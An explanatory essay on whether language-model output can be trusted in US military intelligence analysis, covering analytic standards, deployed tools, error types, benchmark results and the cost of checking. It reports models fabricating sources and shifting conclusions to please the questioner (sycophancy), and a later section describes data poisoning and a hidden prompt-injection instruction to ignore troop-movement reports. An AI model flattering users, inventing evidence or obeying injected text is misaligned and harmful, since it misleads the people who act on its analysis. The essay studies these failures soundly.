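# How reliable AI must be for military intelligence analysis, and whether people can check its output

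## What intelligence analysts produce and where language models are used

Intelligence analysis is the work of turning information about foreign governments, armed forces and other groups into judgements that a commander or policymaker can act on. Those people cannot gather the information themselves, and would not have time to read it all if they could. Martin, in *AI and expertise*, calls the arrangement a delegation: decision-makers hand their senses, and much of their sense-making, to a service with satellites, intercepts and recruited agents. (Martin is the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst.)

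In the United States, analysts have begun to delegate part of this work in turn to language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models work quickly but are sometimes wrong. How good they must be before a commander may rely on them depends on how much of their output people can check, so it helps to know what analysts write and what standards it must meet under their own rules.

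### From a question to a report

Suppose a commander near a disputed border asks whether the neighbouring army's air-defence brigade will move up to the border in the next two weeks. The work usually starts with collection. A satellite photographs the brigade's depot, an intercept station records its radio traffic, a case officer questions a source, and someone reads the local press. This produces raw reporting, such as a time-stamped image, a translated phone call, or a source's account of what his cousin in the brigade told him. Any of it may be accurate, mistaken or planted by the other side. A raw report contains what the source said but doesn't indicate whether the agency believes it.

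An analyst then searches this material along with years of older files, discards most of it, weighs the rest and drafts an answer. Supervisors review the draft, and other agencies may have to agree to it. Only after that does the report go to the commander. It is now finished intelligence, meaning an evaluated and reviewed report issued to decision-makers. Review is part of the official definition. In the glossary to ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a "disseminated analytic product" is one that an agency's analysts created, that the agency reviewed or validated, and that it then sent to readers outside. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which sets common rules for the US intelligence agencies.)

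Some people in the profession want to combine these steps. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes using AI to collect, analyze and disseminate intelligence at the same time. It is less clear where review would fit in that process.

### What the rules require of any report

Two directives govern finished analysis in the US, and both predate language models. The main one is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Under it, analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine standards of "tradecraft", the profession's term for sound working methods.

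Several of the nine standards apply directly to the brigade. The analyst has to describe how good the sources are, so the reader should be told that the human source has his information second-hand. The analyst also has to distinguish evidence, such as "two fuel convoys reached the depot on Tuesday", from judgements about it, such as "the brigade is preparing to move". The analyst has to consider plausible alternatives too, such as the possibility that the fuel is for an annual exercise. Where appropriate, the report should name indicators that would change the assessment, such as the arrival of tank transporters.

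ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements in order to reduce the risk of being wrong, so a model that hedged every sentence would also fail the standard.

The second directive, ICD 206, covers citation. An analyst must add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a judgement depends on one. The endnote must identify the source clearly enough for a reader to find and retrieve it, and it should point to the most original source that presents the information in usable form. An analyst who learns about the fuel convoys from a chatbot's summary therefore still has to find and cite the report behind it. The directive also encourages a source summary statement, a short account of how strong the whole body of evidence is and where sources conflict.

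As an exception, in a crisis or during time-sensitive military operations, an agency may send out a report without its full sourcing if it reissues the report with the sourcing within 30 days. In these situations, a commander may already be reading a report whose evidence he cannot fully trace.

Officials enforce these standards, though often late. ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished products against them and reports the results to Congress every year. CIA (2026) announced in February 2026 that its director had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 products, after an outside board reviewed hundreds of reports from the previous decade. The stated faults were political bias and poor tradecraft. If the board was right, human reviewers had approved 19 defective reports, some perhaps years earlier, so the existing process is an imperfect standard for judging a machine.

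### How analysts express likelihood and confidence

An answer to the commander might read as follows:

> The brigade will probably move to the border within 14 days. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because two independent sources report fuel deliveries but no imagery confirms them.

ICD 203 gives analysts two sets of terms for likelihood, including "probably," and attaches a percentage range to each term. It strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets.

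| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how well founded the analyst's judgment is, which depends on the amount and quality of the source material and how well the analyst understands the subject. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a roughly even chance of landing heads, while an analyst with one shaky source may think an attack very likely but have low confidence in that view. To stop readers from confusing the two, the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood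 in the same sentence, which is why the sample needs two sentences.

An edit that would be a matter of taste in ordinary prose can therefore change the assessment in a finished report. If an editor, human or machine, changes "likely" to "very likely" while tidying a paragraph, the estimate moves from 55–80% to 80–95%.

### What a language model does

A language model is a large neural network trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It writes by repeating that prediction, adding each result to the text so far. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. What it learns is stored in billions of numerical settings, with no record of which document taught it what, so text the model writes on its own comes with no source to check it against. Retrieval-augmented generation gives the analyst a source to check. The system first searches a chosen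 collection of documents, copies the most relevant passages into the model's input, and instructs the model to answer from them, usually with references. But the model still composes its answer by prediction, so it can misstate a passage it was given. If the search misses a crucial report, the answer will also omit it, with no sign that anything is missing.

### What analysts use the models for

Search and triage, which means sorting material by whether it deserves a person's attention, is probably the easiest use to justify. Eric Miller, an adviser on open-source intelligence at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence agency, told the trade publication ExecutiveBiz that his agency wants AI to help sift "tens of millions" of items, more than any staff of analysts will read. If AI ranks the items badly, analysts will miss some important ones, but they also miss important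 items when they run out of time.

Machines have been used for longer in the next task, translation. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, automates translation and speaker identification in more than 90 languages so that analysts can concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts. The translations are awkward to check because an analyst who does not read the language has to ask a linguist, and linguists were already scarce.

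The best-known summary tool is Osiris, which the CIA built for open-source material such as news and social media. It also lets analysts ask a chatbot follow-up questions. ExecutiveBiz reported that it was in use across the 18 US intelligence agencies by August 2026. Its classified counterpart at the DIA is ChatDIA. Breaking Defense's *DIA centralizes AI efforts with Digital Modernization Accelerator* describes it as the first such chatbot on the top-secret network that the agencies share. The DIA released it on a small scale in autumn 2025 and expanded it that December. The agency's chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney, wants to move on to "agents", models that carry out a series of steps with some independence, including on classified networks.

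The CIA has announced more about drafting than about other uses. On 9 April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech that the agency would give analysts AI "coworkers" inside their analytic software. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that these would help draft key judgements (the main conclusions of a finished report) and edit for clarity. Ellis added that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) gave a timetable of two years. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

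In the same speech, Ellis disclosed that the CIA, which ran more than 300 AI projects in 2025, had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The significance of this is hard to judge, partly because accounts differ. Semafor wrote that no human took part, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* called the report fully autonomous, while Defense One wrote only that AI generated it. The phrase "intelligence report" is also ambiguous. ICD 206 uses it for the material that analysts draw on, so the CIA's report may have been closer to a raw report than to a finished assessment. If it was a finished assessment and nobody reviewed it before it left the agency, it would not meet the directive's definition of a disseminated product.

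The remaining use is testing a judgement that a person has already made. Ellis's coworkers are supposed to compare drafts with the tradecraft standards, and The Decoder lists verifying findings among their tasks. An analyst could ask a model for evidence against the claim that the brigade will move, or for the best case that the fuel is for an exercise. A bad objection wastes a few minutes. It is more dangerous if the model finds nothing wrong with a weak draft and the analyst treats that as a second opinion.

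GenAI.mil covers several of these tasks and is far larger than the other systems. It is a website through which the US War Department, formerly the Department of Defense, offers commercial chatbots to its soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. The department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026, by which time 1.7 million of its more than 3 million people had used the site (ExecutiveGov, *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*). Less than a month later, the site had about half a million "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*) and had received more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Either the new models drew in several hundred thousand people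 within weeks, or the 1.7 million and 2 million counts measure different things.

These figures are not specific to intelligence analysts. The department has approved the site for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and intends the new ChatGPT version for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Still, most of the people who commission, read and act on military intelligence now have access to a chatbot at work.

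### The case for speed

Officials justify these uses mainly by saying they save time. Their own rules support that argument, since ICD 203 requires analysis to arrive in time for its readers to act on it, and even a flawless assessment of the brigade would be useless if it arrived on day 15.

They also argue that waiting to adopt AI is risky. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, says the agency cannot wait for a "risk-free approach" because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Kinney told his director at the time that the DIA risked "driving ourselves into irrelevance". Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without change the agencies could become obsolete before they realize it.

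Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has tried to quantify the gain from AI. In AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future*, he recalls that the Army teaches a fire-support cell to handle 13 or 14 targets a day. In Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 air campaign against Iran, he says US forces dealt with "more than 1,000 a day", or 13,000 in 38 days. These figures conflict, since 13,000 over 38 days is about 340 a day. He is also comparing one cell with an entire campaign, so the ratio cannot measure what AI contributed, and it does not show how many targets were correctly chosen. But even 340 a day is about one target every four minutes, around the clock, and someone has to decide how much checking is possible at that rate.

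### The dispute over checking

Faster drafting does not speed up the steps that follow. According to The Cipher Brief, an analyst may now receive machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to agree, someone to validate the sources and a superior to approve the product. More drafts also lengthen the queue for these steps. Miller of the DIA concludes that an agency producing more reports must automate their release too, which leaves less opportunity for a person to look at each one.

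People disagree about how much checking the models' outputs need. When the War Department launched GenAI.mil, it advertised retrieval and web search as features that "ensure outputs are reliable". In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of an Air Force wing are less confident. They call the ability to summarise everything the agencies know on a topic too powerful to ignore, but note that a model can invent sources and answer the same question differently on different days. Nobody would trust a human analyst who did this. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), another article in the CIA's journal, adds that machine-written assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight.

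Here, a claim is one statement in a report that a reader can check against a source. The error rate, p, is the share of a model's claims that are wrong or unsupported by the sources before anyone checks them. Full verification means checking every claim in an output against its source before using the output.

If p were 5%, to pick a figure for illustration, a machine-written report on the brigade with 40 claims would contain two wrong claims on average, and nothing in the report would show which ones they were. The errors could be a misspelt village and a wrong unit number, or they could be in the claims about the two fuel convoys on which the whole judgement rests. To be sure of finding them, the analyst would have to check the sources behind all 40 claims.

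An analyst who has read the sources behind all 40 claims has done much of the work the model was meant to take over, so the model may save little if every output needs that much checking. Supporters of the tools can reply that checking a claim against a cited source is quicker than finding it in the files, and that a reading list needs less scrutiny than a warning to a commander. Both replies are reasonable, but somebody has to measure how much time checking citations saves and how much scrutiny each kind of output needs.

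## How language models go wrong in analytic work, and how often

How closely an output needs to be checked depends on which errors are likely and how often they occur. People use "hallucination" for most language model errors, though these have different causes and some are much easier to find than others. An analyst can catch an invented fact by opening the cited source, but opening every cited source won't reveal a report that the model left out.

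### Errors that the cited source reveals

Suppose the analyst working on the air-defence brigade asks a model to summarise the reporting, and the summary says that a third fuel convoy reached the depot on Thursday, according to an intercept of 6 May. Both the convoy and the intercept are fabricated. A model writes whatever is probable given the text so far, and after two convoys, each with a reference, a third convoy with its own reference is fairly probable. Nothing in that process checks whether the intercept exists. The sentence looks like those around it, so the analyst discovers the error only by searching for the intercept and failing to find it. Coulthart, Keller and Young (2023), in *What ChatGPT Can and Can't Do for Intelligence*, tried GPT-4 on intelligence tasks and considered plausible but inaccurate answers the greatest risk of using the models of that time.

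A model can also cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. Suppose a model writes in a summary that imagery from 4 May shows missile launchers leaving an air-defence depot, and cites a real imagery report. The report describes covered trucks whose loads nobody could identify. The search step found the right document, but the model then filled in the vehicles that usually leave such a depot. To catch the error, an analyst has to read the cited passage as well as confirm that the report exists.

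Errors that merge two reports are harder to catch. For example, one report says the 12th Brigade received fuel, and another says the 21st Brigade received orders to move by the 15th. The summary says the 12th Brigade has received fuel and orders to move. The model processes all the passages as one long text and can attach a detail from one to the subject of another, especially when names or dates are similar. The resulting sentence has two genuine references, each of which supports half of it.

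The same confusion can happen within a single document. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* that a report on one hacking group often mentions other groups that used the same methods, and that models easily mistake these other groups for the report's main subject.

A model may also state an inference as fact. For example, if the sources report that fuel arrived and that the brigade cancelled its officers' leave, the model may write "the brigade is preparing to move". A phrase such as "which may indicate" is easy to lose when summarising. An analyst who checks the sources will find the evidence but not the conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, the analytic standards require the report to mark it as a judgement.

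### Errors that checking each claim will miss

Suppose one of twelve reports on the brigade says that it takes on extra fuel for an exercise every May, and the summary omits this but is otherwise correct. Checking every sentence in the summary will not reveal left-out evidence, because there is no sentence about it to check. The search step may have failed to retrieve the report, or the model may have had the report in its input and not used it, which is a particular danger with long inputs. Roig (2026) tested 33 models on documents generated from a known set of facts, which allowed exact scoring, and found that the length of text a model can use well is often shorter than the advertised length. An analyst can discover an omission only by reading or searching the sources independently.

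Checking the sources doesn't reveal misplaced confidence either. The summary describes the brigade's move as "very likely", a term that means 80–95%, when the evidence supports something closer to even odds. A model can produce the phrase because it is common in similar sentences, without calculating a probability. The analyst sees an approved term that appears to be used correctly, and the sources don't contain the correct probability to check it against.

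He would need a record of how often the model is right when it expresses that much confidence. Researchers call a model well calibrated if, for example, the statements it makes with 90% confidence are true nine times in ten. Mezzi and colleagues measured GPT-4o's calibration using the probabilities that the model assigns internally to the words it writes. When it extracted facts from threat reports, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 13 to 28 percentage points, depending on the type of fact.

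Finally, a model's conclusion may depend on the wording of the question. The commander asks whether the brigade is preparing to move, and the model answers that it probably is. His deputy asks for evidence that the brigade is staying put, and the model concludes from the same twelve reports that it probably is. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so if people sometimes prefer answers that match their expectations, training rewards agreement. Researchers call the resulting tendency sycophancy. The commander and his deputy each see only one well-argued answer with genuine references, so somebody has to ask again in different words to detect the problem.

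### How far the wording of a question can move the answer

Allen and Peterson measured this effect in *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026). They invented five years of price records for 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger, and built in a known result. The merger raised prices by about 7 to 10% in three departments and had no effect in the other three, or about 4.2% across all six. They gave the records to fourteen models that could run statistical code. In the neutral prompt, they asked the model to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. Another prompt began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger", and in a third they asked the model to show that hospitals do not.

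The fourteen models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, o3 and o4-mini; Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet; Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash; and xAI's Grok-4 and Grok-4 Fast. Allen and Peterson collected 2,160 answers, half of them on a copy of the data relabelled as retail sales.

The researchers measured each model's steadiness by how much its estimate dropped under the "did not" prompt, as a share of its neutral estimate. If a model estimates 4% when asked neutrally and 1% when asked to show no effect, its estimate has dropped by three quarters. The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt often had the largest drops. The "did not" prompt strongly reduced the estimates of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, and the retail data showed the same overall pattern. An agency that picks its model by accuracy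 scores alone could therefore choose one whose conclusions shift more easily.

Allen and Peterson consider the objection that the models were only following orders, as a staff officer does when told to write the case for one side. They reply that an obliging analyst might change the presentation but should not change the conclusion. That is a good answer as far as the estimates are concerned. However, the instruction to "use the attached dataset to show this effect" is blunter than most requests an analyst would type, and the experiment does not test subtler pressure, such as a mention of what the commander already believes. It also used a table of numbers with one right answer, whereas an intelligence analyst may have to weigh a dozen conflicting reports about a brigade.

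### From wrong claims to wrong reports

Some tests count wrong claims and others count answers with at least one error in them. The two rates can differ enormously. If each claim has a chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, then all n claims in a report are right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each report makes 40 claims, and each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 33% of reports will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^40). For only 1% of reports to contain an error, the error rate per claim would have to be about 0.025%, or one wrong claim in 4,000.

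| Error rate per claim (p) | Reports of 10 claims with an error | Reports of 40 claims with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 87% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
| 0.025% | 0.25% | 1% |

In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that confuses the 12th Brigade with the 21st will probably repeat the mistake in every later sentence about either. *HalluHard*, a benchmark that tests models over several turns of conversation, links the higher hallucination rate in later turns to models building on their own earlier output.

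Clustering changes the share of reports that contain an error, even if p stays the same. Suppose each report makes 40 claims, p is 1%, and all the errors fall in one report out of 20, with eight in each bad report. Then only 5% of reports contain an error. At the same p, the share could be as low as 1%, if every claim in a bad report is wrong, or as high as 40%, if each bad report has exactly one error. Clustering helps a checker, because finding one error is then a good reason to distrust the rest of the report. But it also makes a bad report worse, since several wrong claims may appear to confirm one another.

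According to Aigazine, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.2 system card that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The figures for GPT-5 were 1.1% and 7.3%. By the formula, a 0.8% error rate per claim would produce errors in 5.8% of responses if a typical response contained about seven independent claims. If responses contained more claims than that, the errors must have clustered in fewer responses, or some were too minor to count as major. At the same 0.8%, a report of 40 independent claims would contain an error 27% of the time. OpenAI used prompts that resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations and had another model grade the answers, so these rates may not apply to intelligence work.

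### Error rates when the model has the documents

The best-known test of summarising is a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software. Models summarise articles from the company's private collection, and a detector looks for statements that the article does not support. Vectara made the current version harder in order to challenge the newest models, so its scores are not comparable with those from the old one. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) reported March 2026 hallucination rates of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

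Those percentages are shares of summaries. If a summary makes ten independent claims, 10.4% corresponds to an error rate of about 1.1% per claim, which is close to OpenAI's figures. The match may be a coincidence, because the detector makes mistakes too. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by Vectara's own researchers, reports that automatic detectors still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately, so a gap of 0.2 points between two models is probably meaningless.

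Models differ much more in how often they invent evidence. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asks 204 questions about a measure that a long document does not contain. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 avoided inventing an answer 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its score is not directly comparable. This is one industry analyst's test of one error, and a model that does well on it may still misstate figures that the document does contain.

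Models do much worse on tests that require them to answer hard factual questions from memory. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model led two such benchmarks by answering about 70% of questions correctly. The rest include abstentions, where the model declined to answer, as well as wrong answers. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that on a Google benchmark, GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions and was right on 64.3% of those it attempted. Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45% of the questions that relied on memory. Because these benchmarks use deliberately difficult questions, they exaggerate the risk of error on well-known facts, but analysts seldom ask about those.

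### Tests on policy reports

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, has run a test similar to an analyst's desk work. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked systems based on language models to sort claims about published policy reports into six categories of truthfulness, which separate, for example, partly inaccurate claims from unsupported ones. The systems chose the right category for 48 to 54% of the claims, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing.

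*The Mirage of Grounded AI*, a commentary from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, gives more details. Its stated author is ChatGPT-5.5, so these details call for the same caution as any machine-written summary. It says that RAND used 240 claims from 14 reports, and that ordinary retrieval scored 48%, while placing long documents directly in the model's input scored 53%. GraphRAG, a form of retrieval that first maps the connections between things in the documents, scored 54%. The scores rose to 75–80% when the only options were true and false.

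If these details are right, the systems lost many of their marks on differences of degree, such as whether a source states something or only implies it. In one example, a claim said that several outcomes among teachers had all risen by a statistically significant amount. One of them had not, but GraphRAG still rated the claim as true. If the claim had been about warning signs in a brigade, the same error would have given a commander one more confirmed indicator than the evidence supports.

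The systems judged claims that RAND supplied rather than writing their own, so the 48–54% does not measure p. Abdurahaman and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest testing newer reasoning models. Neither account identifies the models inside the three systems, so it is hard to say how dated the result is. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a larger test, in which 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek had to predict professional fact-checkers' ratings of more than 6,000 political claims, again on a six-step scale. These models also did poorly, though carefully chosen evidence helped.

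### Tests on cyber threat reports

Researchers have tested models more directly on cyber threat intelligence, the study of hacking groups and their methods, because much of it is public. Mezzi and colleagues asked three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, to extract four types of fact from 350 real reports averaging 3,009 words. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, so one minus precision is close to the error rate p. Recall is the share of relevant items that the model extracted, so one minus recall measures left-out evidence. The ranges below cover all three models with no examples in the prompt.

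| What the model had to extract | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the hacking group | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Campaign (the group and its starting date) | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| Software vulnerabilities exploited | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| Method of attack | 53–68% | 74–83% |

Earlier studies had reported precision of 83–89%, but they used passages of roughly 20 to 100 words. Full reports contain far more irrelevant detail that a model can mistake for the answer. The models did worse still when they had to profile a hacking group from its name and a description, without the threat reports. At most 21% of the vulnerabilities they listed were correct.

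Mezzi and colleagues conclude that giving the models examples or training them further does little good, but their results are more mixed. Further training raised Gemini's precision on methods of attack from 68 to 89%, but cut GPT-4o's precision on group names from 87 to 68%. They also call the models inconsistent, but when they repeated each extraction ten times, the range around a model's average score was never wider than two percentage points. The models could still have got different items wrong each time, but these results alone don't show that they did.

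*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) followed the workflow of professional security analysts, from sorting articles to drafting a report. It tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models with extra training on threat reports. The models picked out most of the important articles, but also many unimportant ones. All four struggled to match attackers' techniques to the standard catalogue that analysts use, though they were better at writing a coherent account of an attack's cause. An analyst could therefore easily receive a convincing account that names the wrong techniques.

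Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, contrast this result with a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge, on which GPT-4o scored 91% and 30 human experts averaged 72%. Newer models have since replaced all those tested on these threat reports, so the figures from those tests are a guide to what goes wrong rather than to how often current models fail.

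### What the research on open sources has measured

Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of AI in open-source intelligence and cyber investigation. More than 20 named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often the finished output of an open-source intelligence system contained fabricated or unsupported statements. The rate was 4%, for a system that retrieved its material from a private collection under favourable conditions that other researchers cannot reproduce.

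If 4% of claims were wrong and the errors were independent, about 80% of 40-claim reports would contain at least one error. Palmieri and colleagues also note that small changes in a prompt's wording can produce substantially different and wrong answers, and that no study in their review tested this systematically for intelligence questions.

### Deliberate deception

Everything so far assumes that the sources are honest. If the neighbouring army knows that someone is listening to its radio, it can broadcast fake orders for the brigade to stay in barracks. A model that summarises the intercept faithfully will then produce a false claim with an accurate reference, and checking the claim against its source won't reveal the error. Human analysts fall for such tricks too, but a good one may wonder why the order went out on an insecure channel, while a model asked only for a summary may summarise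 the order without flagging this.

Language models have been able to write convincing fake threat reports for years. In an experiment described by Palmieri and colleagues, Ranade and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small and long-outdated model, on real threat reports and had it write false ones. Ten professional threat hunters labelled most of the fakes as true, at about the same rate as the genuine reports. The fakes also corrupted a database that software compiled automatically from such reports. Ten people is a small group, but models have improved enormously since GPT-2. Even without a targeted attack, a model that reads social media will take in falsehoods. Palmieri and colleagues also cite a study by Niu and colleagues, which found a misinformation rate of 9% in 1.96 million tweets from 48 open-source intelligence communities.

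An adversary can also attack the model. Coulthart and colleagues warned in 2023 that someone could plant false material in the text a model learns from, where it would be hard to detect. A quicker method is prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in a document. A captured web page might contain an instruction for any AI system to disregard reports of troop movements, written in white text on a white background. The model may follow this instruction because it receives its instructions and its documents as one stream of text.

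The accuracy tests on threat reports leave these attacks out. Mezzi and colleagues excluded them, reasoning that the models had big enough problems without an attacker. Palmieri and colleagues found that every study of agents in their review tested its system only under benign conditions. Their 4% figure therefore doesn't show how a model performs when an enemy chooses some of its input.

### How closely public tests resemble classified reporting

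The public material most similar to real intelligence work comes from training exercises for analysts. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) used three of these exercises, each with a hidden plot scattered across short field reports. The largest had 65 relevant and 46 irrelevant reports. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2. Given the reports directly, the models tended to summarise what the reports stated explicitly and missed the implicit connections that revealed the plot.

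Yousuf and colleagues then added a memory that grouped related reports into lines of investigation, which helped separate relevant reports from noise. A combined score for precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.65 to 0.81 in one exercise but only from 0.56 to 0.65 in another. Even then, the reasoning stayed superficial. These results are old, and some of the difficulty arose because the models could not take in all the reports at once, a limit that newer models have largely removed. But the exercise still resembles intelligence analysis, because the answer has to be pieced together from many reports, most of them uninteresting.

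Most of the newer tests are easier. RAND's claims concern finished, edited reports and, according to the commentary on its study, largely involve one document at a time. The threat reports used by Mezzi and colleagues cover attacks up to 2020, so some of them were probably in the models' training data. Classified intercepts, with their abbreviations, gaps and half-heard names, should not be in the training data of any publicly available model. Public test scores may therefore overstate how well a model will do on secret material.

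An agency also has reason to expect better results than researchers get. Researchers often test a model in its basic form, while an agency can adapt one to its own reporting and restrict it to vetted documents. The agency could then measure the model's error rate on old cases whose outcomes are now known. That test would still miss some errors, because some deceptions were never discovered and remain in the files as good reporting.

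## When checking every output costs more than it saves

Some critics think that checking everything a language model writes takes as long as writing the report by hand, and conclude that these models are useless for intelligence work. Whether they are right depends mostly on how long it takes to check a claim, which researchers have hardly measured in this field.

### The argument that the models are unusable

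Most of the argument's premises appear in work from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, but the conclusion does not. The chief data scientist of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, co-wrote the institute's 2023 study of language models in intelligence, according to Wavell Room's *AI Spy*. techUK's *Large language models and intelligence analysis*, which restates that work, warns that a model's answers can be convincing but false, and that a user who knows less than the model may believe them. It predicts that for the foreseeable future, agencies won't trust models to write finished reports. At best, a model might help with early drafts, like "an extremely junior analyst" whose work needs supervision and substantial revision.

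The Telegraph took this to mean that chatbots could replace only extremely junior analysts. Wavell Room disagreed and expected the models to do far more than sort data and draft low-level reports. The Turing work was less dismissive than the headline. techUK also lists searching huge collections and analysing text as promising uses, and says only that agencies will have to weigh the cost of safeguards against the benefits.

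The next premise is that intelligence agencies cannot tolerate many errors. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), makes this point about the American and Australian agencies. SCSP is a US research group that ran workshops on the subject with an Australian institute. Managers of analysts had banned generative AI, severely limited it, or confined it to narrow uses such as summarising documents. They worried about the models' technical limitations and the lack of clear legal and policy guidance, and they doubted that the models would add much to the work of highly trained experts. SCSP called the first two concerns well founded at the time. The bans are only partial evidence that managers accepted the argument, because missing legal guidance has nothing to do with checking.

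Some commentators, such as Rinesi, conclude that checking every output takes more work than it saves. In *The spy who knew nothing*, Rinesi argues that even a model that only summarises public data and links to its sources "at best creates extra work for the analyst". The worse and more probable outcome, in Rinesi's view, is that everybody starts to treat its output as established knowledge. The agency must therefore choose between checking everything, which saves no time, and letting errors reach the commander.

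Junior analysts' drafts also need checking, but a supervisor seldom opens every source, because the junior has read them and can answer questions about them. When a model writes the draft, nobody has read the sources yet. A junior also improves with supervision and needs less of it the next year, whereas correcting a model's draft does not by itself change the model.

The weak point in the argument is the assumption that checking a claim takes about as long as establishing it.

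### How long checking takes compared with doing the work

Suppose the report on the brigade makes 40 claims (n = 40), and an analyst working by hand needs six minutes to find, read and write up the evidence for each (m = 6). The report takes n·m = 240 minutes, or four hours.

With a model, the analyst first spends s minutes choosing documents and writing the prompt. Checking each claim takes v minutes, and repairing a wrong one takes another r minutes. A share p of the claims is wrong, so the total is

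s + n(v + p·r)

This example uses invented numbers to show which quantities matter. Set-up takes 15 minutes, and repairing a wrong claim takes six minutes, as long as doing the claim by hand. If each check takes four minutes and 5% of the 40 claims are wrong, the total is 15 + 40 × (4 + 0.05 × 6) = 187 minutes. Doing all 40 claims by hand would take 240 minutes, so the analyst saves 53 minutes.

| Minutes to check a claim (v) | Error rate (p) | Total minutes | Saving over 240 minutes |
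|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 187 | 53 |
| 4 | 1% | 177 | 63 |
| 4 | 0% | 175 | 65 |
| 2 | 5% | 107 | 133 |
| 6 | 5% | 267 | −27 |

Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% saves only ten minutes, and a flawless model would save about two more. Halving the checking time saves 80 minutes. If checking takes as long as doing the work, the analyst loses 27 minutes by using the model. When every claim is checked, the time saved therefore depends mainly on the ratio of checking time (v) to the time the work takes without the model (m). With a 5% error rate, the model saves time only if each check takes less than about 5.3 minutes. With four-minute checks, it would still save time if a quarter of its claims were wrong, provided that the checker found every error.

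A lower error rate helps much more if the analyst may skip some checks. If he checks only the ten claims the judgement rests on, the job takes just under an hour at either error rate. But the 30 unchecked claims would contain an average of 1.5 errors at a 5% error rate and 0.3 at 1%. Whether 0.3 is acceptable depends on what the commander will do with the report.

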